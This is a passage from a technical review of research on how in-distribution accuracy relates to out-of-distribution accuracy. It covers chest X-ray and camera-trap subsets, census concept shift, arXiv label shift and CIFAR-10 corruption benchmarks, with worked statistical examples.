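| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6 | 0.81 | −0.30 | 0.35 |

These correlations come from the paper's appendix, which gives −0.46 for the X-ray subset, while the main text gives −0.60. Both are below the threshold, but they differ, so the exact value is uncertain.

The evidence is weakest for PACS and for hospital 5 of Camelyon17. Salaudeen and colleagues write that using rank correlation does not change their conclusions, but the rank correlation is positive for these two subsets. A few unusual models may therefore be causing the negative *r*. The PACS subset is also tiny, and its *r* of −0.30 has a standard error of 0.17. On CivilComments, the true limit could be well above 47%, because the next size they tried was 50,000 comments, or 95% of the total, where *r*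 was back at 0.98.

Judging by their patch counts, the two Camelyon17 hospitals are not the ones the WILDS benchmark holds out. This may partly explain why the overall correlations here are so much stronger than the loose trend Miller and colleagues found on the benchmark's usual test hospital.

### Can an optimizer always find such a subset?

The negative trend on the selected X-rays remained strong for models that the search did not use, so these images must have something in common that affects new models too. Among tens of thousands of images, there will be some on which better models do worse by chance, and an optimizer could select those. But if the trend were only chance, it should disappear on new models.

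A random split of the models is an imperfect test because it puts closely related models, such as ResNet-50 and ResNet-152, on both sides. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with whole architecture families kept apart, for instance with ResNets only in the search and vision transformers only in the final test. The correlations changed in strength, but the X-ray subsets still showed a negative trend, which is the paper's best answer to the objection.

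In random subsets of 5,000 or more X-rays, the correlation was about 0.85, the same as in the full set. Smaller sample size alone therefore doesn't make the correlation negative in subsets of this size.

The team also selected the images that models misclassified most often, to see whether OODSelect merely finds difficult ones. On the X-rays it found something else:

| Number of X-rays | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
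|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.93 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 20,000 | −0.97 | 0.85 | −0.07 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Difficult images alone can thus produce a moderately negative correlation, but only OODSelect finds a strong one, and it does so over a wide range of subset sizes. On hospital 5 of Camelyon17, however, OODSelect did no better than choosing the most misclassified patches. The correlation was −0.43 for 5,000 patches chosen by OODSelect and −0.44 for the 5,000 most misclassified.

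None of these comparisons rules out wrong labels as the cause of the negative trends. Suppose an X-ray shows a healthy chest but is labelled "finding". A poor model calls it abnormal about half the time and is marked right, while a good model usually calls it normal and is marked wrong. Accuracy on such images therefore falls as models improve, even if no spurious feature is involved. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the most-misclassified comparison deals with label noise, but the wrongly labelled images need not be among the most misclassified, since poor models often agree with the wrong label.

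Hospitals can also follow different labelling rules. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the radiologist's report only mentioned the disease as a possibility, a looser rule than the one for the NIH or Indiana images. A model that learns the training hospitals' rule more precisely can lose accuracy at a hospital with another rule. This would be concept shift, which would need a different remedy than a shortcut would.

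The final test is also limited because it uses new models but the same images. It shows that models with higher ID accuracy consistently do worse on particular X-rays, but not that this would hold for 77% of the next batch from the same hospital. Nor does it show how to recognise those X-rays before knowing their labels.

### What the subsets contain

The camera-trap subset is the easiest to interpret. Its models were trained on photos from three Terra Incognita camera locations and tested on photos from a fourth. In the examples from Salaudeen and colleagues, the selected photos show partly hidden bobcats and infrared images, while the excluded ones show centered bobcats in daylight. This would fit models that rely on conditions common at the training cameras.

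The team compared patient and clinical data between the selected subset and the full test set. The share of images without a finding was almost the same (39% and 38%), so a change in class balance is an unlikely explanation. The two sets did differ by a statistically significant amount in sex, race, medical devices and a group of pleural conditions (which affect the lining around the lungs). But in samples this large, even a small difference is significant, and a difference in composition doesn't show which feature misleads the models.

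The figures for pleural conditions are also puzzling. The paper gives their prevalence as 68% in the subset and 61% in the full set. If 39% of the subset has no finding, at most 61% should have a pleural condition, so the prevalence figures may be percentages of a different total.

Medical devices are a plausible source of error. Zech and colleagues mention earlier evidence that many NIH images of a collapsed lung also show the chest tube used to treat it. A network could learn to detect the tube and then miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients, for whom a diagnosis matters most. Nobody has shown that this happens in the OODSelect subset.

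Salaudeen and colleagues also used language and vision models to describe how the selected images differ from the training images. For Terra Incognita, the descriptions included frost, motion blur and glare, which are reasonable guesses. But they also included "x-ray or radiographic" for the everyday photos in VLCS and "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches in PACS. The team considers the approach unreliable. Selecting the images whose CLIP features were least similar to those of the training data did not reproduce the negative trends either.

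Salaudeen and colleagues ran a separate search for each subset size, and the resulting subsets overlapped more than random ones would. They call this evidence of coherence, but it shows only that the searches tend to select the same images. Those images could share a visual feature or a labelling error, or they could have several unrelated problems.

Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the negative trend. These models classify an image by comparing it with written class names, without training on the dataset in question. Their lowest correlations between ID accuracy and accuracy on the selected subsets were still positive:

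| Dataset | Lowest correlation, zero-shot models |
|---|---|
| VLCS | 0.62 |
| PACS | 0.78 |
| Terra Incognita | 0.84 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.94 |
| Camelyon17 | 1.00 |

Salaudeen and colleagues caution against reading this as robustness. Zero-shot models have not been trained on the ID data, so both sets of images are OOD for them. Or both could be ID, since the datasets are public and may have been in the pretraining data.

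If wrong labels were the main cause of the negative trends, better zero-shot models should also do worse on the selected images. They do better, which suggests that the other models learned something misleading from their particular training data. This argument is more convincing for everyday photos than for X-rays and tumour slides, where a zero-shot model may be too inaccurate for wrong labels to matter much.

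### CIFAR-10-Neg: a test set built to reverse the trend

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, had already built a negative test set from individual images and checked it for wrong labels. For each image, they plotted how often networks classified it correctly against the networks' overall ID accuracy. The curve rises for many images but falls for some. One photo labelled "Dalmatian" also contains a football. Only the more accurate networks recognise the ball, which leads them to give an answer other than "Dalmatian".

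To measure such declines, they defined a non-monotonicity score:

score = ∫ max(0, −d*A*/d*p*) d*p*

Here *p* is a network's overall accuracy and *A*(*p*) is the probability that a network with that accuracy gets the image right. The score is the sum of all the falls in the curve, without subtracting the rises. If *A* falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and then rises to 0.5, the score is 0.3.

They then built CIFAR-10-Neg in four steps:

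1. They started with the test set of CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.
2. They kept only images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly, to remove wrong and ambiguous labels.
3. They trained several ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and calculated the score of each remaining image.
4. They selected the 100 images with the highest scores in each class, for a total of 1,000.

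As ordinary networks improved from 60% to 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, their accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 percentage points. The search used only ResNet-18, but DenseNet-121 showed the same decline, so the effect is not limited to one architecture.

CIFAR-10-Neg is a much more selective test set than the X-ray subset. Miller and colleagues found a tight positive trend on 70,000 CINIC-10 images, and 1,000 images would be only 1.4% of those. CIFAR-10-Neg shows that a clean negative subset can exist alongside a tight positive trend, but it gives little indication of how common such images are.

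Networks pretrained on ImageNet had a positive trend on CIFAR-10-Neg, as did CLIP models. Fully fine-tuned CLIP reached 100% accuracy, but this result follows from the second step and isn't evidence of robustness. Pretraining also removed nearly all of the falling curves on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, which is stronger evidence because Kaplun and colleagues had not filtered that set with CLIP. The images are therefore not inherently confusing for better models, and how a network reached its accuracy also matters.

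Kaplun and colleagues found ID test images in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on which better models do worse, so this can happen without any distribution shift. As a control, running OODSelect on held-out ID X-rays would show how large a negative subset it can find there. Salaudeen and colleagues searched only the OOD images, so it is unclear how much of the 77% is due to the change of hospital.

### Satellite images: no reversal in the worst region

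Dividing a test set into groups does not always reveal a negative trend. On Waterbirds, average accuracy can rise while accuracy in the worst predefined group falls, but on the satellite images of FMoW-WILDS, accuracy in the worst region follows the same kind of rising line as average accuracy.

The models assign each image to one of 62 types of building or land use, such as a shopping mall or a road bridge. For each of two later periods, Miller and colleagues computed average accuracy and accuracy in the worst of five world regions. After they excluded models with very low accuracy, the linear fit had an R² of at least 0.98 in all four cases.

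The worst region was usually Africa, which had fewer training images than any other region except Oceania. Models with higher ID accuracy were also more accurate in Africa, though still less accurate there than elsewhere.

The tight regional trends in FMoW-WILDS do not rule out a negative trend in a subset of one region's images. African images on which better models do better could outnumber those on which they do worse, as in the X-ray data. Salaudeen and colleagues did not include FMoW-WILDS in their search.

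## Census records and arXiv abstracts: prediction in other places and later years

For models that predict income from census records, ID accuracy tracks OOD accuracy fairly well when only the mix of people changes, but poorly when people with the same recorded characteristics earn different amounts in the new place. When models sort research papers from later years into subject categories, a change in how common each category is can make ID and OOD accuracy move in opposite directions.

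### Moving a model to another place or year

*On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced WhyShift, a benchmark of five tabular datasets. Three come from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, and models use them to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, still lives at last year's address, or has public health insurance. With the other two, models predict whether a taxi ride takes more than 30 minutes and whether a road accident causes a long delay.

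The team compared 22 algorithms, from logistic regression to XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees. They tried 200 settings of each algorithm per comparison, for more than 86,000 configurations in total. For seven pairs of training and test data, they also estimated how much of the best XGBoost model's loss of accuracy came from a change in p(y|x) (concept shift) rather than in p(x) (covariate shift):

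| Task | Training data → test data | Loss (points) | Share of loss from p(y\|x) (%) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi ride | New York City → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100 | 0.511 |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89 | 0.191 |
| Same address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82 | 0.371 |
| Health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62 | 0.379 |
| Accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60 | 0.038 |
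| Health insurance | 2010 → 2017, New York | 6.4 | 13 | 0.749 |
| Income | younger → older Californians | 11.2 | 0 | 0.841 |

The trend is much tighter in the two pairs where p(x) accounts for most of the loss. But R² does not fall steadily as the share of the loss from p(y|x) rises, since the taxi pair has the highest share but the accident pair has the lowest R². Only two pairs support a tight trend under covariate shift, and one of them is artificial. Liu and colleagues created it by resampling Californians so that most of the training data came from people under 25 and most of the test data from older people.

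A loose trend can still be positive. If the line rises, an R² of 0.191 corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, which Salaudeen and colleagues would still count as accuracy on the line because it exceeds their threshold of 0.3. Only the accident pair, with a correlation of 0.19, would fall below that threshold.

Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs in the wider benchmark. Concept shift accounted for more than half of the loss in 87% of the pairs with a loss above 8 points. For income models trained in four states, it did so in 67 of the 69 pairs with a loss above 5 points. But for accident models trained in Florida or Minnesota, covariate shift accounted for most of the loss in 13 of 18 such pairs.

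The 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets, 45 methods and 90,000 configurations. Concept shift was still the most common kind of shift, and algorithms designed for robustness did no better than ordinary ones.

### Splitting a loss into two parts

The attribution method, which Cai and colleagues developed, compares a model's errors on the same kinds of people in both places. Write *R*_A(*x*) for the model's error rate on people with characteristics *x* in the old state A, and *R*_B(*x*) for the same in the new state B. The loss of accuracy is then

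loss = (E_S[*R*_A] − E_A[*R*_A]) + E_S[*R*_B − *R*_A] + (E_B[*R*_B] − E_S[*R*_B])

E_A and E_B are averages over the people of each state. E_S is an average over a shared mix of people, which gives the most weight to characteristics that are common in both states:

*s*(*x*) ∝ *p*_A(*x*) *p*_B(*x*) / (*p*_A(*x*) + *p*_B(*x*))

The middle term holds the mix of people fixed and changes the state, so it measures concept shift. The first term changes the mix from A's to the shared one, and the last changes it from the shared one to B's, so together they measure covariate shift. In practice, the weights for the shared mix come from a classifier trained to tell A's records from B's.

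Suppose that everyone is either a manager or a cook, and a model's only input is occupation. Managers make up 40% of state A and 60% of state B. In state A, 80% of managers and 10% of cooks earn more than $50,000. In state B, the share is still 10% for cooks but only 40% for managers.

The best model for state A predicts "more" for managers and "less" for cooks. It is wrong on 14% of people in state A and 40% in state B, so its accuracy drops by 26 points. The shared mix is half managers and half cooks. From state A to state B, the error rate on managers rises by 40 points and the error rate on cooks stays the same, so concept shift accounts for 20 points of the drop. The outer terms add 1 and 5 points, so covariate shift accounts for the other 6.

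The next table adds three worse models and a second version of state B, in which managers earn as much as in state A and only the mix of occupations differs:

| Prediction for managers | Prediction for cooks | ID accuracy (%) | OOD, only the mix changes (%) | OOD, managers' pay changes too (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| less | random guess | 38 | 32 | 56 |
| less | less | 62 | 48 | 72 |
| more | random guess | 62 | 68 | 44 |
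| more | less | 86 | 84 | 60 |
| R² with ID accuracy | | | 0.87 | 0.02 |

Two of the models have an ID accuracy of 62%, but their OOD accuracies after the pay change are 72% and 44%. The first does well on cooks, whose pay is the same in both states, and the second does well on managers, whose pay differs. Concept shift can scatter the points in this way when models with the same ID accuracy do well on different occupations.

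The example also shows that the attribution depends on the model. The model that predicts "less" for everyone gains 10 points in state B after the pay change, so there is no loss to attribute. The shares for XGBoost in WhyShift therefore may not hold for the other algorithms. The method can't compare people whose characteristics occur in only one state. It attributes errors on them to covariate shift, even if the new state's pay is unusual for those people.

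### When the dataset lacks a relevant column

Concept shift in a dataset can be covariate shift in an unrecorded variable. In the example, suppose that in both states 85% of managers who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, compared with 35% of other managers. If 90% of managers are fluent in state A and 10% in state B, the overall figures are 80% and 40%, as before. With a column for fluency, p(x) differs between the states but p(y|x) does not, whereas without that column the difference looks like concept shift.

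Liu and colleagues found a real case of this. To see where the income model trained in California went wrong in Puerto Rico, they fitted a model to each place and looked for the people for whom the two models' predictions differed most. These were largely college graduates in fields such as management, business and education. They suspected that language mattered, so they added English proficiency, which the survey records but the income dataset had left out. XGBoost's accuracy loss fell from 10.3 to 2.1 points, and all 22 algorithms became more accurate in Puerto Rico. Adding English proficiency made no significant difference in South Dakota.

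Adding the language column raised XGBoost's accuracy in Puerto Rico from about 72% to 80%, which is still below a trivial baseline. A model that predicted an income of less than $50,000 for everyone would be 89.4% accurate in Puerto Rico and 58.9% accurate in California, because those are the shares of people in the dataset who earn less than that.

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, generalize the argument about missing variables. If an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the label, a change in how common it is can produce covariate, label and concept shift at once. They report all three kinds in each of the eight tabular datasets they examined. Their figures for concept shift are doubtful, though. They measure it as mutual information, which cannot exceed 1 bit when the label has two values, yet seven of the eight figures are close to 2.

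Averaged over the eight datasets, the five methods ranked in the same order by accuracy on ID and OOD data, with XGBoost first on both (85.2% ID, 77.0% OOD). This does not contradict the loose trends in WhyShift, because an average over datasets can hide reversals within one of them.

### Newer models for tables

Tabular foundation models are pretrained on many tables and make predictions for a new one without further training. They use the new table's labelled rows as context, much as a chatbot uses examples in its prompt. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues tested nine of these models on three datasets from TableShift, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023). On all three, models with higher ID performance tended to have higher OOD performance,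 as in earlier results for older kinds of model. This is modest evidence, because the paper compares at most nine models per dataset and reports no correlation coefficients.

The exceptions were clearest on HELOC, where models predict whether someone will repay a home-equity loan. ID AUC ranged only from 0.70 to 0.74, and two models with middling ID scores did best OOD. The ID test set has just 278 rows, which gives each score a standard error of roughly 0.03, so much of the ID ranking may be due to chance.

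Label shift alone can't explain the losses on HELOC, although Loza and colleagues attribute them to it. AUC compares the scores of repaid and unpaid loans, so changing only the proportion of each leaves it the same. A real fall in AUC means the loans within at least one class also changed.

*Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) compares one of these foundation models with XGBoost on nine datasets from WhyShift and TableShift. XGBoost was more accurate under both kinds of shift, but its lead was smaller under covariate shift. The two kinds of shift come from different datasets, which may explain some of the difference.

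A tight trend on tabular data can mislead. *Data Curation Matters* (2025), a study of models trained on tables converted to text embeddings, warns that predictions of OOD performance can be spurious when models collapse. Suppose half of the models always give the same answer and score 50% on both the ID and OOD tests, while the other half score around 80% on both. A line through the two clusters has a high R², even if ID accuracy is unrelated to OOD accuracy among the useful models.

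How much accuracy falls may be easier to predict than which model will do best. *TabMF* (2026) represents each dataset as a point and measures the distance between the ID and OOD points. Across nine TableShift tasks, this distance had a rank correlation of 0.933 with the average loss of accuracy. The distance does not measure whether the models keep the same accuracy ranking out of distribution.

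### WildTime-arXiv: a trade-off in later years

arXiv is an online archive of research papers, most of them in physics, mathematics and computer science. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of changes over time, used about two million of its papers from 2007 to 2022. A model reads a paper's title and predicts which of 172 categories it belongs to. Training data come from earlier years and OOD test data from later ones, while the ID test uses held-out papers from the training years.

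Teney and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model, on this task. They call the texts abstracts, but the benchmark supplies titles. They compared ERM to class balancing, mixup (which blends pairs of training examples), selective mixup and an adjustment for label shift. As on Waterbirds, they plotted every epoch of ten runs per method. ID accuracies ranged from roughly 44% to 54%, and OOD accuracies from roughly 39% to 49%.

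They found a clear trade-off between ID and OOD accuracy, both between methods and across seeds and epochs within a method. The epoch with the best ID accuracy often didn't have the best OOD accuracy. They give no correlation coefficient, and results from a single very small network can't show whether larger language models have the same trade-off.

### How category frequencies can reverse the trend

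Suppose a title about attacking neural networks could belong to either computer security or machine learning, and such titles make up the same share of both categories. Security accounts for 70% of the two categories' papers in the training years and 30% in later years. A model that always answers "security" for such a title is right 70% of the time in the training years and 30% later. A model that ignores the frequencies and picks each category half the time is right 50% of the time in both periods. Learning the old frequencies raises ID accuracy on these titles by 20 points and lowers OOD accuracy by 20.

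Adjusting for label shift replaces the old frequencies with the new ones after training:

adjusted score(*y*) ∝ score(*y*) × *q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the frequency of category *y* in training and *q*(*y*) is its frequency in the new data. In the example, the scores of 0.7 for security and 0.3 for machine learning become 0.3 and 0.7. The model now answers "machine learning", which is right 70% of the time in later years and 30% in the training years. The adjustment therefore raises accuracy in later years but lowers it on the ID test.

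Developers usually don't know *q*(*y*), but they can estimate it without labels, using a method that Lipton and colleagues proposed and Teney and colleagues cite. Suppose a classifier assigns 80% of security papers and 20% of machine-learning papers to security on held-out ID data. If it assigns 38% of the new papers to security, the true share *q* of security papers must satisfy 0.8*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.38, so *q* is 30%. With 172 categories, this becomes a system of 172 equations, and the estimates for rare categories can be very noisy.

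Both the adjustment and the estimate assume that p(x|y) stays the same. This is only partly true for arXiv, where the typical wording of each category changed along with its size. Yao and colleagues note that the phrase "neural network attack" began in the security community and later became more common in machine learning.

The best evidence that category frequencies matter here comes from experiments that changed them in training. *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup* (Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad, 2023) compared many ways of choosing training examples on a random tenth of the arXiv data. The closer the category frequencies in training were to those in the test data, the higher the OOD accuracy. Drawing equally from all 172 categories did very badly, because the later frequencies were nearer to the original ones than to equal shares. A model trained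 with the test set's own frequencies, which a developer wouldn't have, fit the same pattern, and the pattern appeared again in every later test period.

These experiments explain differences between methods better than they explain the decline between epochs. The category frequencies in the training data stay fixed during an ERM run, and a network can learn them early. A later decline could instead come from learning the vocabulary of the training years too closely. Teney and colleagues did not separate these two possible causes.

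Two other Wild-Time datasets show that a later test date does not by itself reverse the trend. In one, models predict from hospital records whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days. The larger class made up 78% of the training records and 67% of the later ones, so there was label shift here too. But Teney and colleagues found a mostly positive relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, and balancing the classes in training improved both. They measured performance by AUC, which a model can't raise just by learning how common each class is.

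In the other dataset, models classify American high-school portraits as male or female, and portraits from later decades are the OOD test. ID and OOD accuracy again mostly rose together, with a small trade-off only among the most accurate models.

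## CIFAR-10 with added noise: corrupted images

For models trained on CIFAR-10, ID accuracy predicts accuracy on foggy images almost perfectly, but it predicts accuracy on images with random noise only loosely. Fog and noise are both covariate shifts, because they change the image but not what it shows. In the census data, trends were fairly tight when covariate shift caused most of the accuracy loss, but the noisy images show that covariate shift doesn't guarantee a tight trend.

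### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of damage, which they call corruptions, to ImageNet's validation images. They made a CIFAR-10 version, CIFAR-10-C, in the same way. The corruptions fall into four categories:

- Noise: Gaussian noise (a random change to every pixel, as in photos taken in low light), shot noise and impulse noise.
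- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

One extra corruption per category brings the total to 19. Each has five severity levels, so the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images become 950,000, with their labels unchanged.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet:

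corruption error = sum of the network's error rates over the five severities / the same sum for AlexNet

The usual summary score is the mean over the 15 main corruptions. Researchers are asked not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmark should measure how networks cope with damage they have not seen.

### Fog and Gaussian noise

Besides fog (R² of 0.990), Miller and colleagues found close linear fits on CIFAR-10-C for brightness, snow, frost, defocus blur, elastic stretching, spatter and colour saturation, with R² values of about 0.94 or more. Several other corruptions showed no linear trend, and Gaussian noise had one of the worst fits.

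Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, got similar values for fog (0.995) and snow (0.974). They used neural networks from Miller and colleagues' collection, so their result is more a check on the analysis than an independent replication.

Newer results also suggest that accuracy on noisy images is unusually unstable. *ODF-Net* (2026), which introduces a network design for degraded images, reports baselines for ordinary networks trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 scored 62.4 ± 3.75% on Gaussian noise and 75.3 ± 0.12% on defocus blur. The margins for a ResNet-50 were closer together, at 2.48 points on noise and 1.09 points on blur.

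Large differences between architectures also occur outside CIFAR-10. *uTHCD-C* (Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash, 2026) tested nine networks on handwritten Tamil characters with ten corruptions, including noise, blur and thinned pen strokes. The networks had similarly high ID accuracy, but their mean corruption error relative to VGG16-BN ranged from 0.75 for ConvNeXt to 1.85 for MnasNet. This score averages over all ten corruptions, so it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from noise.

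Miller and colleagues suspected the trend depends on how the noise is distributed across the image. Standard Gaussian noise is isotropic, meaning it changes every pixel independently and by the same amount on average. They compared it with noise that had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, so it varied most where the images vary most, and neighbouring pixels tended to change together. Both kinds of noise had similar overall strength and were tested on the same models. R² was 0.44 with isotropic noise and 0.93 with covariance-matched noise.

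Baek and colleagues repeated the comparison using agreement, the share of images on which two networks predict the same class. The trend between ID and OOD agreement was also stronger with covariance-matched noise.

### Why isotropic noise breaks the line

A linear classifier shows how this can happen. Suppose two classes are equally common and their inputs have means *m* and −*m*. Within each class, the inputs are normally distributed with covariance *S*, a matrix that records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The classifier multiplies each feature by its weight in *w*, adds the results and chooses a class by the sign of the sum.

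For an input from the class with mean *m*, this sum has mean *w*·*m* and variance *w*ᵀ*Sw*. As in the calculation for the tumour slides, accuracy is Φ(mean / standard deviation), so on the probit scale

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) = *w*·*m* / √(*w*ᵀ*Sw*)

Isotropic noise with variance τ² adds τ² to the variance of every feature. This puts an extra term under the root, which depends on the squared length of the weights:

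Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = *w*·*m* / √(*w*ᵀ*Sw* + τ²|*w*|²)

Dividing one by the other gives

Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) / Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = √(1 + τ²|*w*|² / *w*ᵀ*Sw*)

All classifiers lie on one line through the origin only if this ratio is the same for every *w*. That requires *S* to be a multiple of the identity matrix, which means all features vary equally and independently. If the noise instead has covariance *kS*, the ratio is √(1 + *k*) for every classifier, so they all still lie on one line.

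Take two features with *m* = (1, 0.2) and *S* = diag(1, 0.01). The classes are far apart on the first feature, but it varies a lot. They are close together on the second, but it hardly varies, so it is the better guide on clean data. Isotropic noise has variance 0.25 on both features. Covariance-matched noise has covariance 0.25*S*, which makes the total 1.25*S*. The accuracies in percent are:

| Classifier | Weights | Clean data | Isotropic noise | Covariance-matched noise |
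|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | (1, 0) | 84.1 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| Best for isotropic noise | (0.80, 0.77) | 88.2 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| Second feature only | (0, 1) | 97.7 | 65.3 | 96.3 |
| Best for clean data | (1, 20) | 98.7 | 68.7 | 97.7 |

The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, half that of the first feature and five times that of the second. It therefore slightly lowers the accuracy of a classifier that uses the first feature and greatly lowers the accuracy of one that uses the second. Covariance-matched noise affects each feature in proportion to its standard deviation, so all four classifiers lie on a line with slope 1/√1.25, or about 0.89, on the probit scale.

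Photographs resemble this example in that they vary a lot in broad patches of light and colour but little in fine detail, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Isotropic noise is equally strong at both scales, so it swamps the fine detail first. Two networks with the same ID accuracy could differ greatly on noisy images if one relies more on fine detail. Artificial fog might preserve the trend because it also varies mainly in broad patches, but this is a guess. Miller and colleagues say their theory doesn't explain why fog and noise behave so differently.

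The theory also covers shifts that move the class means. If there are many features that vary equally and independently, and the means move in a random direction, the points stay close to a line. A random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights, so moving the means that way barely affects the classifier. The possible deviation from the line shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d*, where *d* is the number of features. An adversary who knows the weights can choose a direction that does affect the classifier, and then the points no longer stay close to a line.

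### Regularization and noise augmentation

The extra term τ²|*w*|² also explains why some training methods move models off the trend. Ridge regression, a standard form of regularization, minimizes the squared error plus a penalty on |*w*|². Noise augmentation adds fresh random noise to the training inputs. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, the two have the same effect. Averaged over noise *n* with variance τ² per feature,

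E[(*y* − *w*·(*x* + *n*))²] = (*y* − *w*·*x*)² + τ²|*w*|²

In the example, training on clean data without a penalty gives the weights (1, 20). Training with added noise of variance 0.25, or with the equivalent penalty, gives weights proportional to (0.80, 0.77). The second classifier is 10.5 points less accurate on clean data and 14.9 points more accurate under isotropic noise. Plotting both classifiers shows a trade-off between the two accuracies, even though they learned from the same examples.

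Miller and colleagues saw this in a simulation with 500 features, ten of which had a hundredth of the variance of the rest. Under isotropic noise, only the logistic and ridge regressions with strong penalties on |*w*|² did well. Penalizing the sum of the absolute weights did not produce good OOD accuracy. But on CIFAR-10-C's fog images, changing the regularization of ridge classifiers, random-feature models and ResNets only moved them along the line. Miller and colleagues did not run the same test with trained networks on Gaussian noise, so the simulation is the main evidence for this part of the explanation.

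Noise augmentation can also reduce accuracy on other corruptions. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) compared an ordinary network with one trained on Gaussian noise and one trained on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes designed to fool a network. Training on Gaussian noise helped more against noise corruptions, while adversarial training helped more against blur. Both specially trained networks did much worse than the ordinary one on fog and contrast. On the most severe contrast corruption, the adversarially trained network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary one.

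Averaging over all corruptions or over severities can hide such exchanges. When *CNS-Bench* applied seven levels of the contrast corruption to ImageNet images, the ranking of models changed between levels.

### When the test resembles the training augmentations

Researchers usually follow the rule against training on the test corruptions, but their augmentations can still resemble those corruptions. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) give the example of overlaying several shifted copies of an image, which looks much like motion blur. Networks trained on such overlays made far fewer errors on blurred images, while networks trained with colour changes did not improve.

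To measure the resemblance, they ran images through a pretrained network before and after a transformation and averaged the change in the network's features. Call this average change *f*. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then

distance = min over sampled augmentations *a* of ‖*f*(*a*) − average *f* of the corruption‖

They use the minimum because a few similar training images are enough to keep the error low. When they trained on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

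They then tested 512 combinations of nine simple augmentations on CIFAR-10-C. The rank correlation between this distance and the error was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions, and brightness was one of the exceptions.

If similarity explains the gains, they should shrink on dissimilar corruptions. Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and kept a set of ten that were far from the old ones but about equally hard for ordinary networks. They fixed the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed. The table gives error rates in percent for three published augmentation methods. AutoAugment learns which transformations to use, AugMix overlays several transformed copies of an image, and Patch Gaussian adds noise to square patches:

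| Augmentation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10, new corruptions | ImageNet-C | ImageNet, new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard only | 27.0 | 27.1 | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 19.4 | 21.0 | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 11.1 | 16.0 | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 17.0 | 23.8 | 49.3 | 56.6 |

Patch Gaussian does better than AutoAugment on both standard benchmarks but worse on both sets of new corruptions. On ImageNet, its advantage over standard training falls from 8.8 points on the standard benchmark to 1.1 on the new corruptions. AugMix keeps more of its advantage, perhaps because it uses a wider range of transformations, so some are more likely to resemble a new corruption.

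Even the remaining gains can depend on one or two corruptions. Without two of the ten new ImageNet corruptions, a type of noise and a checkerboard pattern, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian had errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, compared with 57.4% for standard training. The new corruptions are not simply harder than the original ones, because several robust networks that do not rely mainly on augmentation did not consistently do worse on them. Mintun and colleagues recommend developing methods on one set of corruptions and testing them on a dissimilar set.

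In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures in LAION, a huge collection of web images used to train many vision models. A model trained on web images may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because it has already seen similar corruptions. They propose replacing ImageNet-C's corruptions with six very artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a photo as a mosaic of other pictures or cutting it into bent vertical strips.

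Their best evidence is that the distance between image collections, by a standard measure, was about 70 between LAION and the new images but only about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. They also point out that the new images are harder for models, but this is weaker evidence because the team set the highest intensity of each distortion so that either people or a particular vision model could only guess. Even so, the best models matched or outperformed the best of 19 human participants.

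### Tighter trends on ImageNet-C

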